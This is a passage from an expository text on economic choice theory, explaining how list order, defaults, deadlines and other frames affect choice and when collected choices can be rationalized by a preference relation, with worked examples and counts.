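Algebraists know this result in another form. Applying PI to three options gives D(D(a, b), c) = D(a, D(b, c)), which is the associative law. *Quasitrivial semigroups* (Couceiro, Devillet and Marichal, 2017) shows that every associative operation that always returns one of its two inputs comes from a ranking with ties. The operation returns the higher-ranked input, and for each class of tied inputs it either always returns the first or always returns the last. This is a simple consequence of work on semigroups that Kimura and McLean did long before economists modelled choice from lists. The short proof above that the two kinds of tie cannot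 mix follows the 2017 paper.

### Rankings for fixed orders

The theorem uses one preference with ties to describe choices from lists in all orders. To connect it with property α, we fix an ordering O of X and, for each set A of options, let c(A, O) be the choice when A's members are listed in that order. With O fixed, c(·, O) is a choice function on sets.

D satisfies PI if and only if this choice function satisfies property α for every ordering O.

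Suppose D satisfies PI, and therefore LIIA. Let B be a subset of A that contains c(A, O). Deleting unchosen options from the list for A gives the list for B, so the choice stays the same, as α requires. For the converse, suppose α holds for every ordering, and suppose we delete an unchosen option from any list. Some ordering O of X agrees with the order of the original list, and therefore also with that of the shorter one. By α, the choice from both lists is the same, so D satisfies LIIA. Rubinstein and Salant use this argument in a result about randomly generated orders, in the special case where one order has probability 1.

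Since α is equivalent to rationalizability, a D that satisfies PI gives one strict ranking for each ordering O. We can write this ranking down. Option x ranks above option y under O if

- x ≻ y, or
- x and y are tied with the label "first" and x comes before y in O, or
- x and y are tied with the label "last" and x comes after y in O.

So the preference still determines the order of the classes, while the members of each class follow O or its reverse. For the satisficer, this gives the ranking from the previous section, with satisfactory options in search order followed by unsatisfactory ones in reverse search order.

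Suppose an employer gives Adams and Baker an A, Clark a B, and Davis and Evans a C. She hires the one she interviewed first when choosing between candidates with an A. If all the candidates have a C, she hires the one she interviewed last, because she remembers that interview best.

| Interview order | Ranking that reproduces her choices |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Clark, Davis, Evans | Adams ≻ Baker ≻ Clark ≻ Evans ≻ Davis |
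| Evans, Davis, Clark, Baker, Adams | Baker ≻ Adams ≻ Clark ≻ Davis ≻ Evans |
| Davis, Baker, Evans, Adams, Clark | Baker ≻ Adams ≻ Clark ≻ Evans ≻ Davis |

The five candidates can appear in 120 orders, but these yield only four rankings, because the ranking depends only on who comes first in each of the two tied pairs. In general, a class with m members can be arranged in m! ways, and the number of rankings is the product of these numbers over all classes. A satisficer with three satisfactory and two unsatisfactory options has 3! × 2! = 12 possible rankings.

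An observer who knows that the employer satisfies PI needs only two of the 120 orders to work out her preference and labels. Any order and its reverse will do, because every two-item list appears in one or the other. In the table, reversing alphabetical order changes the winner between Adams and Baker, and between Davis and Evans, so these are the tied pairs. The candidate interviewed earlier wins in one pair and the candidate interviewed later wins in the other, which gives the labels. If the firm always interviews alphabetically, the observer cannot tell whether Adams beats Baker because of a better grade or an earlier interview.

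A tie in this sense also does not necessarily mean that the chooser is indifferent. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a satisficer's satisfactory options are all tied, although she may value some more than others. Someone who can arrange the list and wants her to do well should put the better ones first.

The rankings for different orders are closely connected because the order affects a two-item list only by determining which item comes first. If we could freely choose an employer's ranking of three candidates for each of the six orders, there would be 6⁶ = 46,656 ways to do it, but only 20 of them would come from a choice function from lists. Suppose she ranked Adams above Baker under the order Adams–Baker–Clark, but Baker above Adams under Adams–Clark–Baker. Both orders put Adams before Baker, so the two rankings would imply different choices from the same list, (Adams, Baker).

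The general model of frames allows the position of someone who never applied to affect the choice, if the frame is an ordering of all potential candidates. Salant and Rubinstein therefore suggest requiring the same choice from any two orderings that put the available options in the same sequence. With this requirement, if every fixed order yields a ranking, the choices collected over all orders satisfy WARP, because they consist of all the best options under ≽. An employer who has a ranking for each order can therefore violate WARP in her collected choices only if something besides the sequence of actual applicants influences her.

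### One ranking for every order

A single strict preference describes D across all lists if D also satisfies Order Invariance, which requires the same choice from any two lists that have the same members. If two options were tied, D's choice from a list of just those two would depend on their order, so Order Invariance rules out ties. By the theorem, D then always takes the unique best option under ≽. Conversely, someone who always takes the best option under a strict preference satisfies both conditions.

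Each condition can hold without the other. A satisficer with two satisfactory options meets PI but not Order Invariance. The median voter from the first section picks the same candidate whatever the ballot order, so he meets Order Invariance, but he violates property α and therefore LIIA.

In the algebraic version, Order Invariance corresponds to commutativity, meaning that swapping the two inputs does not change the result. Couceiro and colleagues counted the operations with and without this requirement, and their counts also give the number of choice functions from lists that satisfy the axioms.

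| Options | Choice functions from lists | Satisfy PI | Satisfy PI and Order Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | about 3.3 × 10²⁹ | 138 | 24 |
| 5 | about 5.9 × 10¹⁹⁰ | 1,182 | 120 |

With two options, PI excludes nothing, because every list is too short to split into parts that involve a real choice. With five options, letting the order break ties raises the number of permitted functions from 120 to 1,182. That is still a tiny share of all possible functions, so PI is a demanding condition even though it allows the order to matter.

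### A bonus for the current favourite

People who compare options one after another often favour the one they already have in mind. In successive choice, a procedure that Rubinstein and Salant take from earlier work by Salant, a person starts with the first item as her favourite and compares her current favourite with each new item in turn. In one version, every item x has a utility u(x), and the current favourite y gets a bonus s(y). She switches to a new item x only if u(x) > u(y) + s(y).

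Suppose three flats have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the bonus is always 1.5. From the list (0, 1, 2), she starts with 0 and keeps it when she sees 1, since 1 is less than 0 + 1.5. She then switches to 2, since 2 is more than 0 + 1.5. If we delete flat 0, she starts with 1 and keeps it, since 2 is less than 1 + 1.5. Deleting an unchosen flat has changed her choice from 2 to 1, so LIIA fails, and so does property α when the flats are listed in this order.

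PI must fail too. Suppose she sees flat 0 on Monday and flats 1 and 2 on Tuesday, starting afresh on Tuesday. She picks flat 1 from Tuesday's pair. She then compares flat 0 with flat 1 and keeps flat 0, the worst of the three, although she chose the best when she saw them all in a single trip.

Her choices from two-item lists show where the theorem's construction breaks down.

| Flats | Lower value first | Higher value first | Relation |
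|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | tied, first wins |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | tied, first wins |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 ≻ 0 |

Flat 0 ties with flat 1, and flat 1 ties with flat 2, but flat 2 beats flat 0 in either order. The ties are not transitive because a gap of 2 overcomes the bonus but a gap of 1 does not.

If the bonus is less than 1, she always ends up with the best flat. If it is 2 or more, she never leaves the first flat she sees. PI holds in both cases. In the first, the preference has no ties, and in the second, all the flats form a single class labelled "first". PI fails when the bonus is at least 1 but less than 2. More generally, a preference with labels can describe an advantage for early options only if the options fall into separate groups and their order decides only between options in the same group. An advantage that offsets small differences in quality but not large ones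 usually does not divide the options in this way.

Every choice function that satisfies PI is a successive choice function, since PI lets us compute any choice by comparing the current winner with the next item. The example shows that the converse is false. *List-rationalizable choice* (Yildiz, 2016) studies choices made through comparisons that need not form a ranking. In this model, a person always considers options in one fixed order, which the observer does not know, and carries the winner of each comparison forward to the next. The comparisons can form a cycle, as they do for the flat hunter, who considers the options in the order 0, 1, 2 and picks 0 from {0, 1}, 1 from {1, 2} and 2 from {0, 2}.

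Choices of this kind can reveal part of the hidden order. Suppose y is added to a set containing x. Path independence requires the person to choose x from the larger set exactly when she chooses x both from the original set and from {x, y}. If this fails for some set, x violates path independence with respect to y. In Yildiz's model, that can happen only if x comes after y.

In the flats example, she picks 2 from {0, 1, 2} but 1 from {1, 2}. Adding 0 therefore led to a choice of 2 that the prediction excludes, so flat 2 must come after flat 0. The same two choices imply that 2 also comes after 1. Her choices don't reveal the order of 0 and 1, and the order 1, 0, 2 would produce the same choices. Yildiz proves that choices fit his model if and only if the relation "must come later than" contains no cycle. So the model is testable even when no ranking rationalizes the choices.

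### Stopping at the first decline

The employer in the previous section who hires the candidate just before the first decline fails in a different way, because her choices violate LIIA. With candidates worth 1, 2 and 3, she hires 2 from the list (2, 1, 3) but 3 once we delete 1.

From any two candidates she hires the better one, in either order, so the construction gives the ranking 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 with no ties. PI would therefore require her to hire 3 from every list that includes 3. She does so from every list of all three candidates except (2, 1, 3). An experimenter who tested her only on pairs, or on one of the other five orders, would conclude that she always hires the best candidate.

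Her rule is not a successive choice procedure either. If she carried her favourite forward, she would keep 2 when she met 1, and then replace 2 with 3. Instead, candidate 1 ends the search, so a candidate can affect the outcome without becoming the favourite. In *List-based decision problems*, Dimitrov, Mukherjee and Muto (2013) model stopping and choosing as separate decisions, and characterize a rule that covers both satisficing and successive choice with an advantage that depends on position.

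A rule can also fail because neighbours on the list affect each other. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person divides options into good and bad, and picks the good option with the most bad ones in unbroken runs on either side of it, breaking ties in favour of the earlier option. From the list (good₁, bad₁, bad₂, good₂, bad₃), she picks good₂, which has three bad neighbours, over good₁, which has two. If we delete bad₂ and bad₃, each good option has one bad neighbour, so she picks good₁. Her choice changes even though we deleted only options she would never choose, because those options made good₂ look better.

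### Lists with repeated items

So far, no option has appeared twice on a list. In advertising, however, the same product appears repeatedly, and the number of appearances may affect the choice. Rubinstein and Salant extend the model to any finite sequence of options, including those with repeats.

The first-or-last theorem still holds for lists with repetitions, provided PI holds for those lists too. The proof works by cutting a list between two appearances of the same option, which leaves fewer repetitions within the parts, and repeating this until no part contains any. So the number of times an option appears doesn't itself affect the choice. Repeating an advertisement can at most give a product an earlier or later position among products tied with it.

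The equivalence between the two axioms does not survive. The natural version of LIIA for lists with repetitions says that if D chooses a, then adding one more appearance of b can change the choice only to b. Someone who chooses the most frequent item, or the earliest of them if several are equally frequent, satisfies this condition. But consider the list

(a, a, b, b, b, a, a, c, c, c).

Option a appears four times, and b and c three times each, so she chooses a. If we cut the list in the middle, she chooses b from the left half, c from the right half, and then b from (b, c). Option a is the most frequent overall but loses in both halves, as a party with the most votes nationally can lose in every district.

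Repetition raises a further problem if the sequence never ends, because the chooser cannot read to the end, as she could with a finite list, and must decide when to stop. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study infinite sequences made up of finitely many options. They call a rule a stopping rule if, for every sequence, the choice depends only on some finite initial part. Maximizing a preference is not a stopping rule here. On a sequence that does not contain the best option, the chooser would wait forever, because she could never rule out that it will come up next.

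Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that for every stopping rule there is a number k such that the chooser never needs to look beyond the first k items of any sequence. Suppose there were no such number. Then for any length, some sequence would require a longer search. Since there are finitely many options, infinitely many of these sequences would start with the same item, infinitely many of those would share the same second item, and so on. The shared items would form a sequence on which the chooser never stops, which contradicts the definition of a stopping rule. For example, a person who chooses whichever of three products is first to appear three times needs to look at no more than seven items, and needs all seven in the sequence a, b, c, a, b, c, a.

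## Collecting choices across frames: conditions for a preference

An observer who does not see the frame cannot recover a person's extended choice function c(A, f). But if he watches her often enough, he can list everything she chooses from each set, which gives the induced choice correspondence C. Whether a preference relation can describe C depends on how the frame affects her choices.

### Defaults and deadlines

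Suppose a phone company preselects one of its plans on the order page. The frame is this default plan, which may be unavailable to a particular customer. In a model that Salant and Rubinstein use as an example, the customer assigns a value u(a) to every plan a and adds a bonus β(x) to the value of the default x. If x is available and u(x) + β(x) is at least as high as the value of every other available plan, she keeps the default. Otherwise she takes the available plan with the highest value.

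Let the plans Small, Medium and Large be worth 1, 2 and 3 to her, and let the bonus always be 1.5.

| Default | Ranking | From all three | From Small, Medium | From Medium, Large | From Small, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large ≻ Small ≻ Medium | Large | Small | Large | Large |
| Medium | Medium ≻ Large ≻ Small | Medium | Medium | Medium | Large |
| Large | Large ≻ Medium ≻ Small | Large | Medium | Large | Large |
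| Collected | | Medium, Large | Small, Medium | Medium, Large | Large |

When Small is the default, its bonus raises it to 2.5, which is enough to beat Medium but not Large.

A deadline can also be a frame. Suppose a traveller has t minutes to book a hotel. She needs d(x) minutes to assess hotel x, and when the time is up she books the best available hotel she has assessed. If she has not finished assessing any, we assume she books the one she would have finished first. Alder takes 20 minutes to assess and is worth 1, Birch takes 30 minutes and is worth 3, and Cedar takes 10 minutes and is worth 2.

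When she chooses between Birch and either Alder or Cedar, she books Birch if she has at least 30 minutes and the other hotel if she has less. She never books Alder when Cedar is available, because Cedar is better and quicker to assess. Her collected choices therefore have the same pattern as the phone customer's, with Alder, Birch and Cedar in place of Small, Medium and Large. But Birch is the best hotel, while Medium is the second-best plan.

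Frames can take many other forms. In *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025), the frame is a set of options, such as the products that a shop highlights. Highlighting can influence what customers choose, but they can still buy products that aren't highlighted.

### Unrestricted frames explain everything

Salant and Rubinstein prove that if we place no restriction on how frames affect choice, every choice correspondence C comes from some extended choice function. Their construction has one frame for each option x in X. In frame x, the person chooses x from A if x belongs to C(A), and otherwise chooses an arbitrary member of C(A). Across all frames, she therefore chooses every member of C(A) and nothing else.

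Suppose someone always picks tea from tea and coffee, but always picks coffee from tea, coffee and juice. No preference relation rationalizes these choices. In the construction, she picks tea from the pair and coffee from the triple in every frame, which reproduces her choices only by restating them. So if nobody records the frame, the claim that her choices depend on it is untestable, like the claim that steak on one menu is never the same dish as steak on another.

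With three options, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 choice correspondences, because each pair has three non-empty subsets and the full set has seven. Unrestricted frames can produce all of them. Only 13 satisfy WARP, one for each way of ranking the three options with ties allowed. To explain why someone's collected choices should be among the 13, we have to assume something about how she chooses within frames or across them.

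### Partition Independence and WARP

Rubinstein and Salant show that if a choice function from lists D satisfies Partition Independence (PI), then the correspondence that collects its choices over all orders satisfies WARP.

By the first-or-last theorem, D always chooses one of the best options under a preference relation ≽. We can make D choose any of these options by moving it to the front of the list if its class is labeled "first", or to the end if its class is labeled "last". So C(A) is exactly the set of best options in A. Therefore ≽ rationalizes C, and C satisfies WARP.

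Conversely, every correspondence C that satisfies WARP is induced by some D that satisfies PI. Let ≽ be the preference relation that rationalizes C, and let D choose the first ≽-best option on every list. Then D satisfies PI, and it induces C because it chooses each best option in A from a list that starts with that option.

If the chooser is a satisficer, for example, the induced correspondence C(A) contains all the satisfactory options in A, or all of A if none is satisfactory. She chooses one option from every list, and C(A) has several members only because the observer does not see the order of the list.

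Collecting the choices discards which frame each one came from, so someone who takes the first of the top-graded candidates induces the same correspondence as someone who takes the last of them. With three options, the 20 choice functions from lists that satisfy PI induce only 13 different correspondences. With four options, 138 such functions induce 75.

*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) considers a population of satisficers who agree on the value of each option but have different aspiration levels and search in different orders. An analyst who sees only how often people choose each option can narrow down the distribution of aspiration levels, even if he knows nothing about their search orders.

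### A preference without Partition Independence

A particular procedure can have a rationalizable correspondence without satisfying PI. The employer from the first section always hires the middle candidate, or the earlier of the two middle ones. Her choices violate property α when the order is fixed, so her procedure violates PI. Yet total indifference rationalizes her choices collected over all orders.

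The converse above guarantees only that *some* choice function satisfying PI induces C, so this example is consistent with it. One such function here is the rule that always picks the first candidate. An observer who collects choices over all orders cannot distinguish this rule from the middle-candidate rule.

The same is true of every rule that depends only on where options are placed, and not on what they are. Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, study options that a person reaches step by step, for example by clicking through pages of search results or the branches of an online catalogue. They prove that total indifference rationalizes the choices from such a rule when they are collected over all arrangements, because we can put any option in the position that the rule selects.

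This conclusion depends on collecting choices over all arrangements. In an example from Oliva and Zahn, a shop sorts hard drives by capacity and a buyer takes the first one. If we consider only lists sorted from largest to smallest, she chooses like someone who wants as much capacity as possible. She appears indifferent among all the drives if we also include every other order, since she might have taken the first drive there too.

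The probabilities of her choices can show a violation of PI that is not visible in the collected choices. Suppose a random process determines the order of the options, independently of which ones are available. Rubinstein and Salant prove that D satisfies PI if and only if, for every such process, removing an option never makes any remaining option less likely to be chosen. The middle-candidate rule passes this test when all orders are equally likely, because each of n candidates then has a 1/n chance of being chosen. It fails when the order is always alphabetical, because removing c from {a, b, c} lowers the probability of choosing b from 1 to 0.

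### One ordering for each frame

For frames such as defaults and deadlines, we need a condition that does not refer to lists. Salant and Rubinstein propose one called Salient Consideration. It requires that for every frame f there is an ordering ≻_f of all the options such that, for every set A, c(A, f) is the highest-ranked member of A under ≻_f. The frame determines how the person ranks the options, and the person uses that ranking for every set. By the theorem about property α, the condition holds exactly when the choice function for each fixed frame satisfies α.

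The phone customer meets this condition, with the rankings in the table. So does the traveller. If she has 20 minutes, she ranks Cedar above Alder because she has assessed both, and she ranks Birch last because she has not finished assessing it. Choice functions from lists also meet the condition if they satisfy PI, but the middle-candidate rule does not meet the condition.

Salient Consideration already rules out most correspondences. It implies two things about C.

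- If x belongs to C(A) and to a subset B of A, then x belongs to C(B). This is property α for correspondences. An ordering that ranks x first in A also ranks it first in B.
- If C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) = C(A). Under every ordering, the best option in A lies in B, so it is also the best option in B.

Alva and Doğan (2021) prove in *Choice and Market Design* that these two conditions together are equivalent to Plott's path independence. They also prove Aizerman and Malishevski's theorem that, conversely, every path-independent correspondence arises from collecting the best options under several orderings.

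We can construct the orderings much as we constructed a single ranking from property α. We remove any member of C(X) from X, then any option that C selects from what remains, and continue until nothing is left. The order of removal is one ordering. Since C may select several options at a time, different choices of which to remove give different orderings, and we let each ordering be a frame.

To see that this works, take any x in C(A). Starting from X, repeatedly remove a selected option that lies outside A until C selects only options in A. The remaining set S satisfies C(S) ⊆ A ⊆ S, so C(S) = C(A), which contains x. We can therefore remove x next, which ranks it above everything else in A. Conversely, suppose one of these orderings ranks x first in A. Then C selected x from a remaining set that still contained all of A, so x belongs to C(A) by property α.

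With three options, 22 of the 189 correspondences are path independent. So Salient Consideration makes the hypothesis of unobserved frames testable, even without a condition that links different frames.

It also restricts how often each option is chosen. Suppose the probability of each frame does not depend on the available options. Every frame that makes x the best option in A also makes it the best in any subset of A that contains x, so adding options can never raise the probability of choosing x. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, call this property regularity and connect it with path independence. Choice probabilities that are positive for every member of C(A) and zero for the other options in A, for every set A, can satisfy regularity exactly when C is path independent.

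In the camera experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report, adding an inferior third camera raised camera B's share, which violates regularity. If the two groups of respondents were alike and faced the same frames equally often, one fixed ordering per frame cannot explain the rise, so the extra camera must have changed how some people ranked the other two.

### Choosing in a good or a bad mood

Even with one ordering for each frame, there may be no relation that describes the collected choices. In Salant and Rubinstein's example, a person ranks three options x, y, z from best to worst. She takes the highest-ranked available option when she is in a good mood and the lowest-ranked one when she is in a bad mood.

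| Mood | From x, y, z | From x, y | From y, z | From x, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | x | x | y | x |
| Bad | z | y | z | z |
| Collected | x, z | x, y | y, z | x, z |

She never takes y from the full set, so a relation that explains her choices would have to rank x or z above y. But she takes y from {x, y} in a bad mood, which rules out ranking x above y, and she takes y from {y, z} in a good mood, which rules out ranking z above y. So no relation can explain her choices, even one that leaves some pairs unranked.

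The same correspondence describes a school with two places where y has the lowest priority. The school admits x and z if all three apply, and admits both applicants if only two apply. Alva and Doğan study rules of this kind for assigning students to schools. Here C(A) is the group the school admits, rather than a list of what it might choose on different occasions. But no relation describes its admissions either, because whether y gets in depends on whether x and z both apply.

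The missing condition, property γ-extended, requires that if a person chooses x from A in one frame and from B in the same or another frame, then she chooses x from A ∪ B in some frame. The mood example violates it because she chooses y from {x, y} and from {y, z}, but not from {x, y, z} in either mood. If she also had a third mood in which she ranked y first, the condition would hold. For any set, she would then choose each member in at least one mood, so the collected choices would look like total indifference.

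The phone customer satisfies γ-extended. If she chooses a plan from each of two sets, she also chooses it from their union when it is the default, since neither set contains a plan good enough to overcome the default's bonus. The traveller likewise chooses hotel x from the union when the deadline leaves exactly enough time to assess it.

### A transitive relation that may be incomplete

Let ≻ be an asymmetric and transitive relation. Asymmetric means that x ≻ y and y ≻ x never both hold. The relation may leave some pairs unranked. Let C_≻(A) contain the members of A that no other member of A beats under ≻. Salant and Rubinstein's first proposition characterizes the correspondences of this form:

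C = C_≻ for some asymmetric and transitive relation ≻ if and only if some extended choice function that satisfies Salient Consideration and γ-extended induces C.

Suppose first that we have the relation ≻ and need to find the frames. For each option a, we create a frame in which the person uses an ordering that respects ≻ and ranks above a only the options that beat a. Such an ordering exists because ≻ is transitive. If b beats a, then anything that beats b also beats a, so we can put all the options that beat a at the top without having to put any others there. In the phone plan example, Large beats Small and the other pairs are unranked. The three rankings in the table have the required form.

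If nothing in A beats x, the person chooses x from A in frame x. If some y in A beats x, every ordering puts y above x, so she never chooses x from A. The collected choices are therefore C_≻(A). To check γ-extended, suppose she chooses x from both A and B. Then nothing in either set beats x, so nothing in their union does, and she chooses x from the union in frame x.

For the other direction, we start from the extended choice function C and construct the relation. We let x ≻ y if C({x, y}) = {x}, meaning she chooses x over y in every frame. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar relation to assess welfare, but theirs also considers choices from larger sets that contain x and y. The rest of the proof uses three properties of C.

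- Property α keeps beaten options out of C(A). If x belongs to C(A), then α puts x in C({x, y}) for every other y in A, so no such y beats x.
- Property γ brings every unbeaten option into C(A). It states that an option that belongs to both C(A) and C(B) also belongs to C(A ∪ B). If nothing in A beats x, then x belongs to C({x, y}) for every other y in A. By joining these pairs one after another, we find that x belongs to C(A).
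- Property α+ makes the relation transitive. It states that if x is the only member of C(A) and B is a subset of A that contains x, then x is the only member of C(B). Suppose x ≻ y and y ≻ z. By α, neither y nor z can belong to C({x, y, z}), so x is its only member. By α+, x is then also the only member of C({x, z}), which means that x ≻ z.

Salient Consideration implies α, as shown above. It also implies α+, because if x is the only option she ever chooses from A, every frame's ordering puts x first in A and therefore first in B. Property γ is γ-extended restated for the correspondence.

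Without α+, the relation that describes a choice correspondence may not be transitive. For example, let C({x, y}) = {x}, C({y, z}) = {y}, C({x, z}) = {x, z} and C({x, y, z}) = {x}. This correspondence satisfies α and γ, and the relation x ≻ y, y ≻ z describes it, but the relation is not transitive because x and z are unranked. Salient Consideration excludes this example, since a person who chooses x from all three options in every frame cannot choose z over x in any frame.

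### A complete and transitive relation

Calling unranked options tied does not always produce an ordinary preference. The phone customer's strict relation contains only Large ≻ Small, which is transitive because there is no other ranking to chain with it. If we call the other pairs tied, Small ties with Medium and Medium ties with Large, but Large is ranked above Small, so the ties are not transitive.

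Her collected choices also violate WARP. She sometimes chooses Small when Medium is available, and she sometimes chooses Medium from all three plans. WARP therefore requires her to choose Small from all three in some frame, but she never does.

The problem arises only when the bonus is at least 1 but less than 2, as with the flat hunter's bonus for her current favourite. For any other bonus, a preference relation rationalizes the customer's collected choices.

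To rule out such cases, Salant and Rubinstein strengthen γ-extended to property γ+-extended. Suppose a person chooses x from A in some frame and y from B in some frame, and y also belongs to A. The property requires that she choose x from A ∪ B in some frame. The idea is that x is at least as good as y, because she chose x when y was available, and y is at least as good as everything in B. If y = x, the requirement reduces to γ-extended.

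The phone customer violates this condition. She chooses Small from {Small, Medium} when Small is the default, and Medium from {Medium, Large} when Medium is the default, but she never chooses Small from all three, whatever the default. The traveller violates it in the same way, with Alder in place of Small.

For a complete and transitive relation ≽, let C_≽(A) be the set of best options in A. The second proposition is:

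C = C_≽ for some complete and transitive relation ≽ if and only if C is induced by some extended choice function that satisfies both Salient Consideration and γ+-extended.

To get the frames from ≽, we apply the same construction as before to its strict part. In frame a, the person ranks only strictly better options above a, so a comes before everything it ties with. These frames induce C_≽. To check γ+-extended, suppose she chooses x from A and y from B, and y belongs to A. Then x is at least as good as everything in A, including y, and y is at least as good as everything in B. By transitivity, x is one of the best options in A ∪ B, so she chooses it from that set in frame x.

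We define x ≽ y to mean that x belongs to C({x, y}). This relation is complete because C({x, y}) is never empty. To show that it is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Then x belongs to C({x, y}) and y belongs to C({y, z}), so γ+-extended puts x in C({x, y, z}). By property α, x also belongs to C({x, z}), so x ≽ z. The best options in A under ≽ are the members of C(A), by the same argument as in the first proposition, since γ+-extended implies γ.

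We can count how many correspondences remain as we add the conditions.

| Extended choice functions allowed | Correspondences on 3 options | Correspondences on 4 options |
|---|---|---|
| All | 189 | 26,254,935 |
| Salient Consideration | 22 | 485 |
| Salient Consideration and γ-extended | 19 | 219 |
| Salient Consideration and γ+-extended | 13 | 75 |

With three options, adding γ-extended removes three correspondences, all with the pattern of the mood example, one for each option that could be in the middle. Strengthening it to γ+-extended removes six more, all with the pattern of the phone plans, where one option beats another and the third is unranked against both.

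### Conditions for a particular procedure

The two propositions describe which correspondences can arise from extended choice functions with certain properties. They do not imply that every extended choice function with a rationalizable correspondence has these properties. For example, the middle-candidate rule violates Salient Consideration, which the second proposition assumes, but total indifference still rationalizes the rule's correspondence.

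The flat hunter is a counterexample to the first. She violates property α when she sees the flats in the order 0, 1, 2, so no single ordering describes her choices in that frame. Across all orders, however, she chooses flat 1 or 2 from all three, either flat from {0, 1} and from {1, 2}, and only flat 2 from {0, 2}. This correspondence is the same as the phone customer's, and the transitive relation 2 ≻ 0 describes it. A person with limited attention, who examines only the first few options, can likewise violate Salient Consideration and still induce a transitive relation.

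Salient Consideration is the only condition that can fail in this way. Since C(A) contains exactly the options the person chooses from A in at least one frame, γ-extended holds for her extended choice function whenever γ holds for C. Likewise, γ+-extended holds whenever the corresponding property holds for C. Any procedure whose collected choices come from a preference relation therefore satisfies γ+-extended.

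Oliva and Zahn replace Salient Consideration with a weaker condition. If the person chooses x from A in some frame, and B is a subset of A that contains x, then she must choose x from B in some frame, possibly a different one. They prove that, for any procedure, a preference relation rationalizes the collected choices if and only if this condition and γ+-extended both hold. The proof of the second proposition above already shows that these conditions are sufficient, because it uses only α and γ+-extended. The result does not require α+, the property that made the incomplete relation transitive, as a separate assumption.

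The middle-candidate rule passes the weaker test. The employer hires b from (a, b, c) and a from (a, b), but she hires b if we reverse the shorter list. A knockout tournament, another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, can fail it. Suppose a committee votes on three proposals, and majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. The first two proposals on the agenda compete, and the winner faces the third. Whichever proposal comes last wins, so the chair can get any of the three adopted by choosing the agenda. For example, y wins if x and z compete first, because z beats x and then loses to y. But if z is withdrawn, y loses to x under every agenda.

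## What is lost when the frame is not recorded

An observer can record which options a person ever chooses from each set, how often she chooses each one, or what she chooses in each frame. The induced correspondence contains only the first of these. People with opposite opinions of the options may produce the same correspondence, even when a preference relation rationalizes it.

### Advertising

In an example from Salant and Rubinstein, a shopper has seen i(x) advertisements for each product x, and the function i is the frame. She gives every product a positive weight u(x) and chooses the available product with the highest i(x)u(x).

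Let Ann's weights for three soaps, Dew, Fern and Moss, be 7, 3 and 2.

| Advertisements for Dew, Fern, Moss | From all three | From Dew, Fern | From Fern, Moss | From Dew, Moss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Dew | Dew | Fern | Dew |
| 1, 3, 1 | Fern | Fern | Fern | Dew |
| 1, 1, 4 | Moss | Dew | Moss | Moss |
| Collected | all three | both | both | both |

In each frame Ann has a single ranking of the soaps, given by i(x)u(x), so her choices satisfy Salient Consideration. But she will choose any soap in a set if she sees enough advertisements for it. The induced correspondence is therefore C(A) = A for every set A, and total indifference rationalizes it. Any other positive values of u would give the same correspondence, so an observer who has only the correspondence learns nothing about u.

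This conclusion holds only if advertising is unlimited. Suppose each soap has at least one advertisement and at most three. Moss then scores at most 6 and Dew at least 7, so Ann never takes Moss when Dew is available. Fern can still beat Dew, and Moss can still beat Fern. Her collected choices now violate WARP in the same way as the phone customer's in the previous section. The limit makes the correspondence more informative about u, but now no preference relation can rationalize it.

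An observer who counts the advertisements can measure Ann's weights. If Dew has one advertisement, she picks Dew when Fern has two (7 against 6) and Fern when Fern has three (7 against 9), so u(Dew)/u(Fern) is between 2 and 3. If Dew has ten, she switches to Fern when Fern's advertisements increase from 23 to 24, so the ratio is between 2.3 and 2.4. More advertisements give a more precise estimate. The observer can learn only the ratios of the weights, since doubling all the weights would not change any choice.

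Frequencies are more informative than the correspondence, but only if the observer knows something about the advertising. Suppose Ben's weights for two of the soaps are the reverse of Ann's, 3 for Dew and 7 for Fern. Half the time, Ann and Ben each see one advertisement for each soap. The rest of the time, Ann sees three for Fern and one for Dew, while Ben sees three for Dew and one for Fern.

| Record of choices from Dew and Fern | Ann | Ben |
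|---|---|---|
| Ever chosen | both | both |
| How often | half the time each | half the time each |
| One advertisement for each | Dew | Fern |

If both shoppers saw these three advertising patterns equally often, Ann would choose Dew two-thirds of the time and Ben one-third. An observer who knew they saw the same mix could infer that Ann likes Dew more than Ben does, without seeing which advertisements came before each purchase.

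### Attention and preference

Someone deciding what to have for dinner might consider the first few dishes that come to mind and pick the one she likes best. Salant and Rubinstein model this with two strict orderings of the options. The attention ordering O gives the order in which she considers them, and the preference ordering P ranks them by how much she likes them. The frame is the maximum number n of options she considers. From a set A, she chooses the best option under P among the first n members of A under O, or among all of A if it has fewer than n members.

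This rule can violate Salient Consideration (see the previous section), but a transitive relation always describes the collected choices. In this relation, a is above b exactly when a comes before b in both O and P.

To prove this, suppose first that some member b of A is above a in both orderings. Whenever she considers a, she also considers b, which she likes better, so she never chooses a from A. Now suppose that no member of A is above a in both. If n is one more than the number of members of A that come before a in O, she considers only a and those earlier members. Each of them is worse than a under P, so she chooses a. Hence C(A) contains exactly the members of A that no other member is above in both orderings. The relation of being above in both orderings is transitive because O and P are.

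The definition of this relation treats O and P the same way, so two people have identical correspondences if they differ only in that each one's attention ordering is the other's preference ordering. For example, Clara thinks of pizza first, then curry, then soup, but likes curry best, then soup, then pizza. Dan thinks of curry first, then soup, then pizza, but likes pizza best, then curry, then soup.

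| Dishes considered | Clara's choice from all three | Dan's choice from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pizza | curry |
| 2 | curry | curry |
| 3 | curry | pizza |
| Ever chosen | pizza, curry | pizza, curry |

Clara's and Dan's collected choices from each pair of dishes also agree, and in both cases the relation contains only curry ≻ soup. But pizza is Clara's least favourite dish and Dan's favourite.

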